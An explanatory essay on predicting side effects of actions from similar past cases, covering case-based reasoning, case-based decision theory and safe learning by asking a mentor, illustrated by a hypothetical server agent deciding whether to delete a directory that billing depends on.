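# Predicting the side effects of actions from similar past cases, and why it fails for novel actions

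## What it means to predict an action's side effects from past cases

Before acting, a person or a machine often needs to know what effects an action will have besides the intended one. One way to predict them is to recall what happened when somebody did something similar and assume that much the same will happen again. In artificial intelligence, this method belongs to case-based reasoning, a field that grew out of Roger Schank's theory of human memory in the early 1980s. Kolodner (1992), in *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning*, used the word "projection" for the part of case-based reasoning that predicts the effects of a decision or plan.

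Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers has to free space on a disk that is almost full. Over the past few months, it has deleted forty large directories with "cache" in their names, full of files that nobody had changed for weeks. This caused no problems, because the programs that wrote the files recreated them when needed. Now the agent finds a 60-gigabyte directory called rates-cache that looks just like the others. But a billing service on the same machine reads its tax tables from that directory once an hour, and there is no other copy, so deleting it would stop billing within the hour.

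Each of the forty deletions is a case, a stored record of a situation, what the agent did in it and how it turned out. The billing outage would be a side effect, a consequence that was not part of the action's purpose. In retrieval, the agent searches its memory for deletions that resemble the proposed one. In mapping, it matches the parts of an old case to the parts of the new one (old directory to new directory, the program that wrote the old files to the billing service) so that it can carry the old outcome over. In adaptation, it adjusts that outcome for the differences. For example, if a 5-gigabyte cache took a minute to rebuild, a 60-gigabyte one should take about twelve. A careful agent might also notice a problem during mapping, because the billing service can't regenerate its files as the old programs could.

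In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) arranged these operations into a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. They designed the cycle for problem-solving, where the reasoner reuses a past solution such as a diagnosis or a plan. For prediction, the "problem" is the situation together with the action under consideration, and the "solution" is a forecast of what will happen. On the server, the agent decides which features of the present directory to match on, then retrieves the most similar deletions. It reuses them by copying their outcome (space freed, no harm) into a forecast, adapting it where necessary. It then tests the forecast and repairs it if it proves wrong (revise), and stores the experience for next time (retain). *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026), a paper on language models that call software tools,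 still describes the method by the same four steps.

The revise step is hard to apply to side effects. Aamodt and Plaza let the reasoner test a proposal in the real world or in a model, or have a teacher evaluate it. Testing this forecast in the real world means carrying out the deletion. Unless the agent has a simulator, a spare copy of the server or a person to ask, it learns about the tax tables only after it has destroyed them.

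The agent should also record why an action caused a side effect. Kolodner and Guzdial, in *Theory and Practice of Case-Based Learning Aids*, point out that a reasoner who knows only that a plan failed can wonder whether it will fail again but cannot predict it, while one who knows the cause can check whether it is present. "Deleting rates-cache broke billing" is therefore a poor record. If the agent also records that the service had no other copy of the files, it can check for other copies before deleting the next directory.

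### Why rely on cases at all

An agent could instead predict side effects from general knowledge. It could follow a rule (directories named "cache" are safe to delete) or consult a causal model, here a map of which programs read which files and what each does when they are missing. A complete map would be enough to predict what a deletion would break. Kolodner observes that a reasoner who knows everything about a situation can project outcomes by running known inferences forward. Usually, though, the reasoner doesn't know everything. Her example is a battlefield commander whose doctrine covers battles in general but doesn't cover tired troops, a week of rain or the shape of the particular mountains. An agent working on a server has the same problem if, as here, nobody wrote down that the tax tables are stored in rates-cache.

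Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, gives practical reasons for using cases in such conditions. Extracting rules from experts is laborious, and the rules may still not cover what the experts do, but experts are often eager to describe cases they have handled. Updating is easy, since a user can add a missing case without an engineer. And where people understand a domain poorly, cases may be more accurate than chains of imperfect rules, because they record what happened. Clavier, a system at Lockheed, arranged composite parts in a curing oven, a job for which no complete causal model existed. It used the kind of experience that the person in charge of the oven had kept in a card file, and according to Kolodner it worked as well as that person did.

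Leake argues that a case-based system needs to handle only the problems that actually occur, while a system that generates its answers must account for every problem that is possible in principle. This is an advantage when an unfamiliar problem can go unsolved for a while. The argument is weaker for side effects, because the first action on an unfamiliar directory could take down billing.

Predicting from cases still requires theory. To adapt an old outcome to new circumstances, a reasoner has to know which differences matter, and Leake concedes that this brings back the rule-writing problem that cases were supposed to avoid. Many systems leave adaptation to a human user. Others combine cases with theory. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart patients, retrieved an earlier patient's diagnosis and adjusted it using a causal model. Kolodner reports that on familiar patients it was just as accurate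 as the causal model alone and several orders of magnitude more efficient. A similar hybrid on the server would retrieve the forty deletions and then check whether whatever made them safe is also true of rates-cache. That check would require at least a partial map of dependencies, which the agent lacked.

### Two conditions for experience to help

Leake and Wilson (1999) identified two regularities that all reasoning from past cases depends on. Problem-solution regularity means that similar problems have similar solutions, and problem-distribution regularity means that new problems resemble the ones in memory. To predict side effects this way, an agent needs similar actions in similar situations to have similar outcomes, and it needs most of the actions it considers to resemble those it has on record. Leake and Wilson stress that neither regularity is guaranteed.

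Both regularities can fail on the server. Rates-cache breaks problem-solution regularity because it resembles the old caches in name, size and age but not in outcome. Problem-distribution regularity fails if the company moves the agent from developers' laptops to database servers, where it must decide about transaction logs and snapshots but has only caches to compare them with.

Wilson (2001), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, sets out exact definitions, which use two distances. PDist is the distance between a new problem and a stored case according to the system's own similarity measure. RDist is the "real" distance, which an outside evaluator defines according to what the retrieval is for. Here it would be the gap between the outcome on record and what would actually happen, so the agent cannot compute it before acting. The two regularities are then:

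- Problem-solution regularity: for each problem, take the stored cases that are closest by PDist, and find the fraction of them that are also within a tolerance ε of the best stored case by RDist. Average this fraction over the whole sequence of problems.
- Problem-distribution regularity: the share of problems for which memory holds at least one case with a PDist below a chosen limit.

Suppose the agent's memory holds the forty harmless cache deletions and one old case in which a deletion broke a service that depended on the files. That old case is the best available by RDist, but the agent retrieves the harmless ones instead, so the fraction for this problem is 0, which reflects the mistake. Now suppose memory holds only the forty harmless deletions. All forty are equally poor predictors of the outcome, so they tie for best and the fraction is 1. They are also close by PDist, so the problem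 counts as covered. Both scores are perfect even though the deletion took billing down.

This happens because the first formula uses RDist only to rank stored cases, and the second relies entirely on how the system defines similarity. Wilson meant the measures to help maintainers decide when to refine a similarity measure or add cases. They are useful for that, but a high score on both is not evidence that the predictions are right.

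The scores are also averages, so an agent that retrieves badly once in 200 problems gets 0.995 for problem-solution regularity, however harmful that one mistake was. Wilson cites a proof by Boi Faltings that, in prediction tasks, similar problems have similar solutions on average. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes the same result more cautiously, as holding in expectation for simple scenarios. That may be enough for somebody who wants mostly good recipes, but most of the harm from side effects comes from the exceptions.

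Either regularity can also hold for years and then stop. Distribution shift is a change between the situations in which an agent gathered its experience and those in which it uses it. Schack (2023), in *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, distinguishes concept drift, a change in the relation between problems and solutions, from problem-distribution drift, a change in the mix of problems. Concept drift occurs if a software update makes programs keep unsaved work in their cache directories. A deletion identical to an old safe one now does damage, so the old case is misleading. The move from laptops to database servers is problem-distribution drift, where the old cases are still true but mostly irrelevant. Schack adds adversarial drift, where an opponent deliberately changes the cases, as spammers do to get past filters.

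A system can use its own errors to detect drift. CBMatrix, an advisory program for scientific computing that Wilson describes, logged predictions that were much too high or too low. Once the errors formed a consistent trend, it added a rule to correct later predictions. If predictions had been 20 percent too pessimistic, for example, the rule adjusted later ones upwards. This approach suits a domain where a bad prediction only wastes some computing time, but not an agent that deletes things, because it could delete the wrong ones before a trend appeared.

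### How new is a new action?

Deleting rates-cache is a familiar action for the agent, but the setting includes one unfamiliar circumstance that changes the outcome.

Prediction is also difficult when the individual actions are familiar but their combination is new. The agent may have cleared many caches and restarted many services without harm, but never restarted a service right after clearing its cache. A running service may keep working after its cache is cleared because it holds the contents in memory, but fail to start without the cache. The agent's records of the separate actions don't include that failure. Kolodner calls problems "hardly decomposable" when their pieces interact so strongly that solving each piece separately and reassembling them almost always goes wrong, as when the recipe program CHEF added strawberries to a vanilla soufflé. Her remedy is to recall a whole case in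 which somebody has already worked out the interactions, but no such case exists for a new combination.

The most novel actions have no relevantly similar past case. Suppose the agent considers switching on deduplication, a file-system feature that stores identical blocks of data only once. Its only similarity to the old deletions is that it frees space. Its side effects, such as heavier memory use and slower writing, depend on mechanisms that none of the forty cases involves. Leake argues that case-based reasoning can extend to very unfamiliar situations. His examples range from a small child who repeats yesterday's turn towards the donuts, to commentators asking whether Bosnia is another Vietnam, to a headline that called Windows 95 Microsoft's Vietnam. He counts the most distant comparisons as creative reasoning, which seems fair, but a forecast of side effects based on one is a guess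 that needs checking by some other means.

Where an action falls on this scale depends partly on the similarity measure. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe a common one, which scores each feature separately and takes a weighted average. For example, rates-cache matches an old cache on name, file age and size (scoring 1 each) but differs on whether another program depends on the files (scoring 0). If the measure gives a third of the weight to each matching feature and none to dependence, the similarity is 1 and the action is thoroughly familiar. If dependence gets a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the similarity is only 0.3, and an agent with a retrieval threshold of 0.5 has no matching case for the same directory.

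The hard part of measuring similarity is including the right features. The agent can read surface features, such as a directory's name and size, straight from the description, but it has to work out dependence, which is a relation between the directory and something else. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that whether a feature is readily available has no bearing on whether it predicts a case's relevance. Kolodner similarly notes that the ratio of defenders' strength to attackers' helps predict the winner of a battle, while neither figure does so by itself. Structural similarity is likeness in relations, especially causal ones. Matching on it takes more computation than matching on surface features, and people too tend to be reminded of past cases by surface likeness.

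One partial remedy is to attach a set of tests to every stored case, an approach Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues credit to Simoudis and Miller. A retrieved case counts as relevant only if all its tests give the same results in the new situation. For the old caches, a sensible test would be whether any program has the files open. That would stop many bad deletions, but it would probably miss the billing service, which opens its tables for a few seconds every hour.

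Adding more features does not solve the problem by itself either. No two directories are the same in every respect, so a similarity measure that weighs every difference heavily makes every action look new. An agent that acts only when it finds a match would never free any space.

### Three points of failure

A forecast from past cases can go wrong because the agent retrieves the wrong case. For example, it may recall deleting harmless caches even though its memory also holds a record of a deletion that broke a service. The agent may also retrieve the right case but draw the wrong inference from it. It might remember the broken service, blame the outage on the size of the deleted directory instead of the missing files, and go ahead with deleting rates-cache because it is smaller. A forecast can also fail because the agent has no similar case to recall.

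These correspond fairly well to what Kolodner thinks a case-based reasoner's ability depends on. In a journal editorial, she lists how well the reasoner anticipates later uses when it labels cases, how well it interprets a new situation, and how broad its experience is. If it labels cases or interprets the situation poorly, it retrieves the wrong case, and if its experience is too narrow, it has no suitable case to retrieve. Her 1992 article also lists skill at adapting cases, a step that produces many wrong inferences.

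Each failure needs a different repair. Fixing wrong retrieval requires better labels or a better similarity measure, and fixing wrong inference requires better causal knowledge. If there was no case, the agent needs either wider experience or a method that does not depend on experience of the particular action. All three failures look the same from outside, because in each one the agent deletes the directory and billing stops. The agent may not be able to tell them apart either, because, as Kolodner and Guzdial note, a reasoner that fails to recognize a past experience as applicable has no case to apply. To tell which failure occurred, somebody who knows the cause of the outage has to search the memory for an earlier case with the same cause and check whether the agent retrieved it.

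## A decision rule that scores actions by similar cases

David Hume wrote in 1748 that "from causes which appear similar we expect similar effects". *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1995) turned this idea into a formula for making decisions. A person scores each act by how well it turned out in similar past problems, then chooses the act with the highest score. We can use the formula to work out exactly what a case-based reasoner will do when it has no case to recall.

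In the theory's notation, each case is a problem q, an act a and a result r, and M is the set of cases in memory. The utility u(r) measures how good a result was, and the similarity s(p, q), a number from 0 to 1, measures how closely the past problem q resembles the present problem p. The score of an act is then:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r), summed over the cases in M in which the person chose a.

Suppose the agent on the company's server is newly installed and remembers only two cases. In one, it archived old files to a network drive, which slowed everybody's work for an afternoon (utility −1). In the other, it deleted a web browser's cache, which freed space and did no harm (utility +2). Now the disk is filling up again. If the current problem has a similarity of 0.8 to the archiving case, archiving scores 0.8 × −1 = −0.8.

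Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, the agent would start from a list of possible states of the world. In one state, a program depends on rates-cache and there is no other copy, and in another nothing depends on it. The agent gives each state a probability and works out the result of each act in each state. If it puts the chance of a dependent program at 5 percent and values an outage at −100 and a harmless deletion at +2, then deleting has an expected utility of 0.05 × −100 + 0.95 × 2 = −3.1, so even a 5 percent chance is enough to stop the agent from deleting.

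Case-based decision theory has no states and no probabilities. According to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Case-Based Optimization* (1996), similarity plays much of the role that subjective probability plays in expected utility theory, and the decision maker needs to know only what actually happened. This suits problems where nobody could list the states. *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making* (Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson, 2015) gives the example of a manager hiring a technician. She can't foresee every way an applicant might disappoint her, from poor networking skills to a painful divorce that makes him late for work, but she can read references. But nothing in the formula prompts her, or the server agent, to think of a danger that no past case contains.

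*Colour-coded decisions* (Radoc, 2024) cites a result by Matsui that the two theories predict the same behavior once somebody has specified all the problems and the outcome of every act in each. That specification is missing for novel actions.

### What the axioms require

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their formula from axioms, which are conditions on how a person's preferences would change if their memory were different. Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2020), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, set out a later version with four axioms:

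- Order: whatever is in memory, the person can rank all the acts, and the ranking is consistent.
- Combination: if two separate sets of cases each favor act a over act b, the two sets together do so too.
- Archimedean: if one set of cases favors a over b, enough repetitions of it will outweigh any other set.
- Diversity: for any four acts and any order of preference among them, some possible memory would lead the person to rank them in that order.

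A person who satisfies these axioms behaves as if each case gave each act a fixed amount of support and they chose the act with the highest total. With a further axiom, this support can be split into similarity and utility. Similarity is therefore whatever weighting explains the person's choices. An agent can treat rates-cache as almost identical to a browser cache without breaking any axiom, and the theory has no equivalent of Wilson's "real" distance that an outsider could use to call that judgment wrong.

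The Archimedean axiom matters most for side effects. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) illustrates it with a candidate for public office who was once convicted of embezzlement. A voter might refuse to support him however many good deeds he had done since, but the axiom rules this out, because it requires that enough minor good deeds make up for any crime. On the server, suppose a past deletion destroyed a customer database (utility −1,000) in a problem of similarity 0.9, so that it contributes −900 to the score for deleting. Each harmless deletion at the same similarity contributes 1.8, so after 501 of them the score is positive again. That is reasonable if disasters happen at random about once in 500 deletions, but it is a mistake if the disaster had a cause that the agent could have checked for.

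The Archimedean and diversity axioms together also exclude permanent prohibitions. Diversity implies that some memory would make the agent prefer deleting the only copy of a file to archiving it, and the Archimedean axiom implies that enough repetitions of that memory would outweigh any evidence against deleting the file. An agent with a fixed rule never to delete the only copy of anything is not a case-based decision maker in this sense.

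Eichberger and Guerdjikova point out that the combination axiom can fail when a person is testing a hypothesis. Two sets of data may each be too small to reject the hypothesis but large enough together. For example, a few unexplained errors after January's deletions might look like chance, and so might a few after February's, but both months together could show that the deletions were causing them. People often discover side effects this way, but an agent that obeys the axiom cannot change its preference in response to such evidence.

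### An act that nobody has tried

Deleting a browser cache and deleting rates-cache could count as the same act in two problems or as two different acts. If they are different acts, the agent has never deleted rates-cache, so the score for deleting it is a sum over no cases, which Gilboa and Schmeidler define as zero. Archiving scores −0.8, so the agent deletes rates-cache even though nothing in its memory supports doing so.

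Zero is also the aspiration level, the utility of a result that leaves the person neither pleased nor disappointed. As long as some familiar act scores above zero, the person keeps choosing among the acts that have done well. Economists call this satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. As Grosskopf and colleagues explain, a case-based decision maker tries something new only when every act it has tried has a negative score. This is a sensible way to choose a restaurant, because for someone who has disliked every other restaurant on the street, the worst likely result of trying the new one is another bad meal. On the server, the same rule responds to a slightly annoying experience with archiving by choosing an untried act, which causes an outage.

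Grosskopf and colleagues also note that the theory usually doesn't distinguish between an act that resulted in zero utility and one that the person never chose. An act with a thousand neutral outcomes gets the same score as an untried act, so an agent that sees only the score can't tell when it has no experience with an act.

If every familiar act has disappointed and several others are untried, the choice among the untried ones is arbitrary. If the problem is unlike anything in memory, every similarity is zero, so every score is zero too. According to Radoc, the theory assumes that the person then chooses at random, so deleting the files, compressing them and asking the billing team about them would be equally likely.

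In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler allow memory to include cases that the person heard about from somebody else, and even hypothetical cases that express a belief about what an act would have led to. An engineer could add the case "deleted the only copy of the tax tables, billing stopped" even if nobody had ever done it. With a utility of −100 and a similarity of 0.9, this case would give deletion a score of −90. But the engineer could add it only after foreseeing that deletion would stop billing.

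### Similarity between acts

Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves found the default of zero implausible in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997). They imagine a woman choosing between two houses, one in a neighborhood where she used to own a house and one in a neighborhood she doesn't know. She has lived in neither house, so both purchases score zero under the original rule, though her experience would surely influence her. Likewise, a shopper considering a new product will think about how he liked the same company's other products. The problem is worst when an act involves a quantity. A seller who can name any price has infinitely many acts available, and almost all of them are new, but she can learn something about offers at nearby prices from an offer at one price.

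Their solution was to define similarity over pairs, each consisting of a problem and an act:

U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) × u(r), summed over all cases in M, where b is the act chosen in each past case.

Comparing pairs of situations and actions can capture similarities that comparing each part separately would miss. In their example, driving on the left in New York may resemble driving on the right in London, since both mean driving on the wrong side of the road.

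The extended rule lets the agent use its experience of deleting the browser cache to score deleting rates-cache. If the similarity between the two deletions is 0.7, deleting rates-cache scores 0.7 × 2 = +1.4. Under the original rule, deletion won only because archiving had gone badly. If archiving had gone well, with a utility of +1, it would have scored 0.8 and the agent would have left rates-cache alone. Under the extended rule, the agent would delete rates-cache even then, because 1.4 is higher than 0.8. A misleading resemblance has given the agent a positive reason to choose an action it knew nothing about.

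The extension can also lower the score of an untried act, which the original rule couldn't do. Suppose the agent also remembers deleting a mail server's queue, which lost some messages (utility −10). If it gives that case a similarity of 0.3, the case contributes −3 and deleting rates-cache falls to −1.6, below archiving at −0.8. With a similarity of only 0.1, deletion scores +0.4 and still wins. With the same memories, whether the agent causes the outage now depends on the similarity it assigns to the mail-queue case.

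Eichberger and Guerdjikova describe work by Argenziano and Gilboa on whether an agent can learn the right similarity function from experience. Learning converges on a single function when there are many observations and few explanatory variables. If there are few observations and many variables, several functions fit the past, and finding the right one is computationally hard. An agent with a few dozen deletions and hundreds of facts about each directory faces this problem.

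### Scores are not forecasts

A score of +1.4 does not mean that the agent expects a result worth 1.4. Scores are sums, so they grow with the number of cases, and only comparisons between acts matter. For a forecast, one needs an average. Eichberger and Guerdjikova present a version by Billot and colleagues in which the predicted probability of an outcome is its share of the total similarity:

P(harm) = (total similarity of the harmful cases) ÷ (total similarity of all cases).

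If the agent's memory contains forty harmless cache deletions at similarity 0.9 and one harmful deletion at 0.3, the predicted chance of harm is 0.3 ÷ 36.3, or about 0.8 percent. The harmful deletion is the relevant case, but the forty harmless ones outweigh it.

Averaging also hides how novel an action is. If the only case in memory is a harmless deletion at similarity 0.01, the predicted chance of harm is exactly zero, just as it would be at similarity 1. The formula is undefined only when every similarity is zero, because it then divides zero by zero. The number of cases doesn't matter either, so ten cases and a thousand with the same proportions give the same forecast. Eichberger and Guerdjikova instead produce a range of probabilities that depends on the number of observations. This is an improvement for decisions about side effects, because it lets the agent distinguish "probably safe"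 from "hardly any evidence".

### Would a different default help?

If zero is too generous to untried acts, an obvious remedy is to lower it. The theory does this through the aspiration level, H. Each past case then contributes s × (u(r) − H), and an untried act still scores zero, as though the person expected it to turn out at exactly H. For an agent using the original rule with one disappointing experience of archiving, the results are:

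| Attitude to untried acts | H | Score for archiving | Score for deleting rates-cache | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | +3 | 0.8 × (−1 − 3) = −3.2 | 0 | Delete |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.8 × (−1 − 0) = −0.8 | 0 | Delete |
| Pessimistic | −5 | 0.8 × (−1 + 5) = +3.2 | 0 | Archive |

Pessimism avoids the outage here, but the agent would make the same choice if nothing depended on rates-cache. If it had never asked the billing team before, it would avoid asking them for the same reason. Its preference for archiving would also grow with every disappointing result. Each result of −1 is 4 better than the −5 it expects from anything else, so ten of them at similarity 0.8 would give archiving a score of 10 × 0.8 × 4 = 32.

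Optimism has the opposite fault, though in some conditions it eventually leads to the best choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a person who repeatedly faces the same options, each with its own fixed distribution of payoffs. The person moves the aspiration level towards the best average result so far, but raises it above that at longer and longer intervals. They proved that such a person will almost always choose the best option in the long run. The proof relies on the person trying every option, including the worst. An agent that learned this way would have to delete tax tables before learning that deleting them is harmful. A guarantee that covers the first attempt needs a stronger assumption, such as a limit on how much outcomes can differ between similar situations.

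In a group, only some members need to take the risk of trying something new. In a model of farmers or firms adapting to climate change, Eichberger and Guerdjikova found that successful adaptation needed both optimists, who try new technologies and so provide information for everybody, and pessimists, who stick with what they have adopted. A company could likewise let one agent experiment on a test server while the others wait. The experiment would still carry some risk, but the company can choose where to run it.

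A single default gives every untried act the same score, so it can't separate dangerous acts from safe ones. Eichberger and Guerdjikova describe a version of the theory that could, by giving each alternative its own prior weight before any cases count. Setting that weight at −50 for deletions and 0 for questions to the billing team would prevent the outage. But whoever sets the weights must already know which kinds of act are dangerous, so the remaining problem is where that knowledge comes from.

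### Adding theories to cases

One possible source is general theory. An agent that has never seen a billing outage may still know that programs tend to fail when their input files disappear. Eichberger and Guerdjikova describe a 2017 model by Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson that evaluates acts by both similar cases and "scenarios". A scenario, like a state of the world, helps determine an act's outcome, but scenarios may overlap and needn't fully determine it.

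Adding the two evaluations together shows how this could help. Suppose the agent considers deduplication, whose similarity to its past deletions is only 0.05. Forty harmless deletions worth +2 each contribute 40 × 0.05 × 2 = +4. If a scenario in which the server runs out of memory contributes −5, the total is −1 and the agent holds back. At a similarity of zero, the total would depend only on the scenario. Theories therefore have more influence on the decision as a problem becomes more novel, even if their weight stays the same.

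Rates-cache is harder because it looks familiar. At similarity 0.7, the forty deletions contribute +56, so a scenario worth −5 doesn't change the decision. Combining cases with theories therefore helps most when a novel action also looks novel.

The balance can also shift towards cases as experience accumulates. In a 2013 model by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, which Eichberger and Guerdjikova also review, a person spreads belief over many conjectures and drops those that the facts refute. Some conjectures specify the entire course of events, while case-based ones specify only that two occasions with the same characteristics will have the same outcome. Forty deletions can turn out harmless or harmful in about a trillion different sequences, but they form only 780 pairs. If the person has no good way to choose among the sequences, belief in any one of them is tiny, and in the long run case-based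 conjectures outweigh the others. This happens even if the person knows the true probabilities. In a related model by Gayer and Gilboa, if one of the person's rules is never refuted, belief in case-based conjectures instead falls to zero and the person learns the rule.

For a novel action, the case-based conjectures may have all the weight and still make no prediction, because no earlier occasion has the same characteristics. The agent then needs a theory that covers the mechanism causing the harm. These models assume that the agent has a set of theories to choose from and do not explain how it would think of the right one.

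An agent may choose the wrong theory even when the right one is on its list. Gilboa and Samuelson showed in 2012 that if the list is rich enough, picking whichever theories best fit the past predicts no better than chance, because many theories fit the past perfectly but make different predictions about the future. They argued for a prior ranking of theories, which could favor simpler ones. On the server, "cache directories are safe to delete" and "cache directories are safe to delete unless a program needs files it can't recreate" fit the forty deletions equally well, and a preference for simplicity would select the first, which is wrong. In their model, when outcomes are deterministic, this preference eventually leads to the correct theory, but only after events have refuted the simpler ones. The agent on the server would therefore reject the simpler theory only after the outage.

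### Do people decide this way?

Experiments partly support the theory. Grosskopf and colleagues had students act as monopolists choosing one of four production levels in 30 unrelated markets. For each market, the students saw four past scenarios, each showing a different production level, the profit it earned and five market conditions represented by colored symbols. In one example, a scenario with a profit of 3,880 matched the current market on three of the five conditions, and another with a profit of 5,580 matched on one. Multiplying each profit by the fraction of conditions that matched gives 2,328 and 1,116, so a case-based decision maker would choose the production level from the first scenario, while someone who copies the most profitable scenario would choose the level from the second.

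When students learned their profits only at the end, the theory predicted choices better than chance for 32 of 33 students. It predicted more than half the choices of 13 students and more than two-thirds for only 6. It also did better than the rule of copying the highest profit, but that advantage disappeared when students got feedback after every market. The experiment couldn't test the default for untried acts, because the researchers included every production level once in each memory.

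In an experiment by Ossadnik and colleagues with bets on colored balls, case-based decision theory explained participants' behavior better than several rival rules. But Radoc reports that the participants who followed it earned less than those guided by the best or worst possible payoffs.

The theory has also had some success in explaining behavior over time. In *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, Guilfoos and Pape (2016) found that the theory could explain how overall cooperation rose and fell in an earlier experiment with a repeated game.

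The axioms have done less well in tests. Bleichrodt and colleagues asked people to choose among hypothetical investments in Dutch housing. According to Eichberger and Guerdjikova, the results contradicted only the combination axiom, and only when properties could be similar in several different respects. Radoc emphasizes that people used what they knew about one property to judge an unrelated one, which the original theory does not allow. Directories can also be alike in some respects and different in others, so an agent's designers should not expect people's judgments about them to obey the combination axiom.

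Two experiments looked for situations where reasoning from similar cases would mislead people. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) tested whether people who had watched two lotteries would ignore what one revealed about the other, as the original theory predicts. People did not ignore it, but when the lotteries were negatively correlated, the prices people put on them did not fit correct probabilistic reasoning either.

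Radoc had 176 people watch draws from a cage of balls worth £20 or nothing, in five "blue" rounds and five "yellow" ones. The color didn't affect the chance of winning, because every draw came from the same cage. Each person then received a ticket of one color and decided, at each of 35 prices, whether to keep it or sell it. A case-based reasoner who treated color as a mark of similarity would demand a higher price for a ticket whose color had won more often. People instead demanded more for a ticket whose color had won less often, as if it were due for a win.

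## When similarity guarantees a safe choice, and when nothing can

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

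Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an exact version with two possible worlds. In one, the agent earns a point per step as long as it takes action a, but if it takes action b, it falls into a trap and earns nothing from then on. In the other world, a and b are swapped. If the agent has 1,000 steps and takes action a first with probability p, it loses about 1,000 × (1 − p) points on average in the first world and 1,000 × p in the second. Whatever p is, it loses about 500 points or more in at least one of them. A better learning method can't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it acts, and by then it may be in the trap.

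The usual measure of such losses is regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what a reference policy would have earned from the same starting point. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average regret per step shrinks to zero. In at least one of the worlds in Kosoy's example, regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Most proofs that an agent will learn successfully assume that it can recover from any error, for example because somebody periodically resets it. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do after its past errors. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this standard, an agent does perfectly well even if it is permanently stuck in a state where every action is equally bad. Neither approach is much use for an agent that might delete the only copy of the tax tables. That agent needs either to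 know in advance what is dangerous or to have somebody to ask.

### A limit on how wrong a similar case can be

The agent on the server does have forty past deletions to go on. They tell it something about rates-cache only if what was right in one situation is nearly right in a similar one, and a proof requires a number for "nearly". Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption local generalization:

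|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here s is the present situation and s′ an earlier one. The mentor is a trusted supervisor, and m(s) is the action the mentor would take in situation s. The function μ(s, a) gives the chance that taking action a in situation s avoids a catastrophe, meaning any error that nobody can repair. The left side compares doing what the mentor would do now with copying what the mentor did in the earlier situation. The constant L limits how fast the difference can grow with the distance between s and s′.

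For example, suppose L is 2 and an engineer once deleted a directory at distance 0.03 from the present one. If the choice she would make for the present directory has a 99 percent chance of avoiding disaster, copying her earlier choice has at least a 93 percent chance.

The agent's memory holds the mentor's actions but not their outcomes. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent never observes μ, because in practice we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent trusts a past action because the mentor chose it.

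Even with local generalization and a perfect mentor, the agent may have to keep asking for help indefinitely. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe eventually. The proof represents situations as points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in the next.

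With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe on average. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions and asks the mentor about 1,000 of them. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100 percent.

To exclude such cases, both papers assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that can't produce too many arbitrary patterns of actions. (Formally, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are somewhat random.) For example, a mentor who deletes every directory older than some cut-off fits this assumption, but one who tosses a coin for each directory doesn't.

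### Asking when no case is close

The algorithm in the 2025 paper starts with an empty memory and repeats these steps:

1. The agent observes the situation.
2. A default learner proposes an action. In one version, it takes a weighted vote among candidate policies.
3. The agent finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If the distance to that situation is above a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the situation and the action.
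5. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.
6. On a random selection of steps, whether or not the situation is familiar, the default learner also learns from the mentor's answer, and the agent asks for one if it hasn't already. In the voting version, the candidate policies that disagreed with the mentor then lose weight. Answers on other steps only go into memory.

The search in step 3 covers only cases with the same action. If the default learner proposes deleting a directory, a case where the engineer archived a very similar directory doesn't count. If the mentor has never chosen the proposed action, there is no nearest case, so the agent treats the distance as infinite and asks. Case-based decision theory's original rule would give the untried action a score of zero and might choose it.

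The default learner limits how often the agent makes a mistake, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can add to the risk of catastrophe. If the agent takes a wrong action without asking, the mentor must have taken the same action in some situation within ε of the current one. By local generalization, the mistake adds at most L × ε to this risk, so the total added risk is at most L × ε times the number of mistakes.

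The threshold has to balance safety against the number of questions. For T decisions and situations with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that:

- the agent's added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor, summed over the whole run, is at most T^(−1/(2n+2))
- the number of questions is at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))
- the regret in ordinary reward is also at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

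The result for reward follows from the one for risk, since a catastrophe can lose at most the reward for the whole run. The 2024 paper covered only avoiding catastrophe. Its bounds were T^(−1/(2n+1)) for the added risk and T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) for the number of questions.

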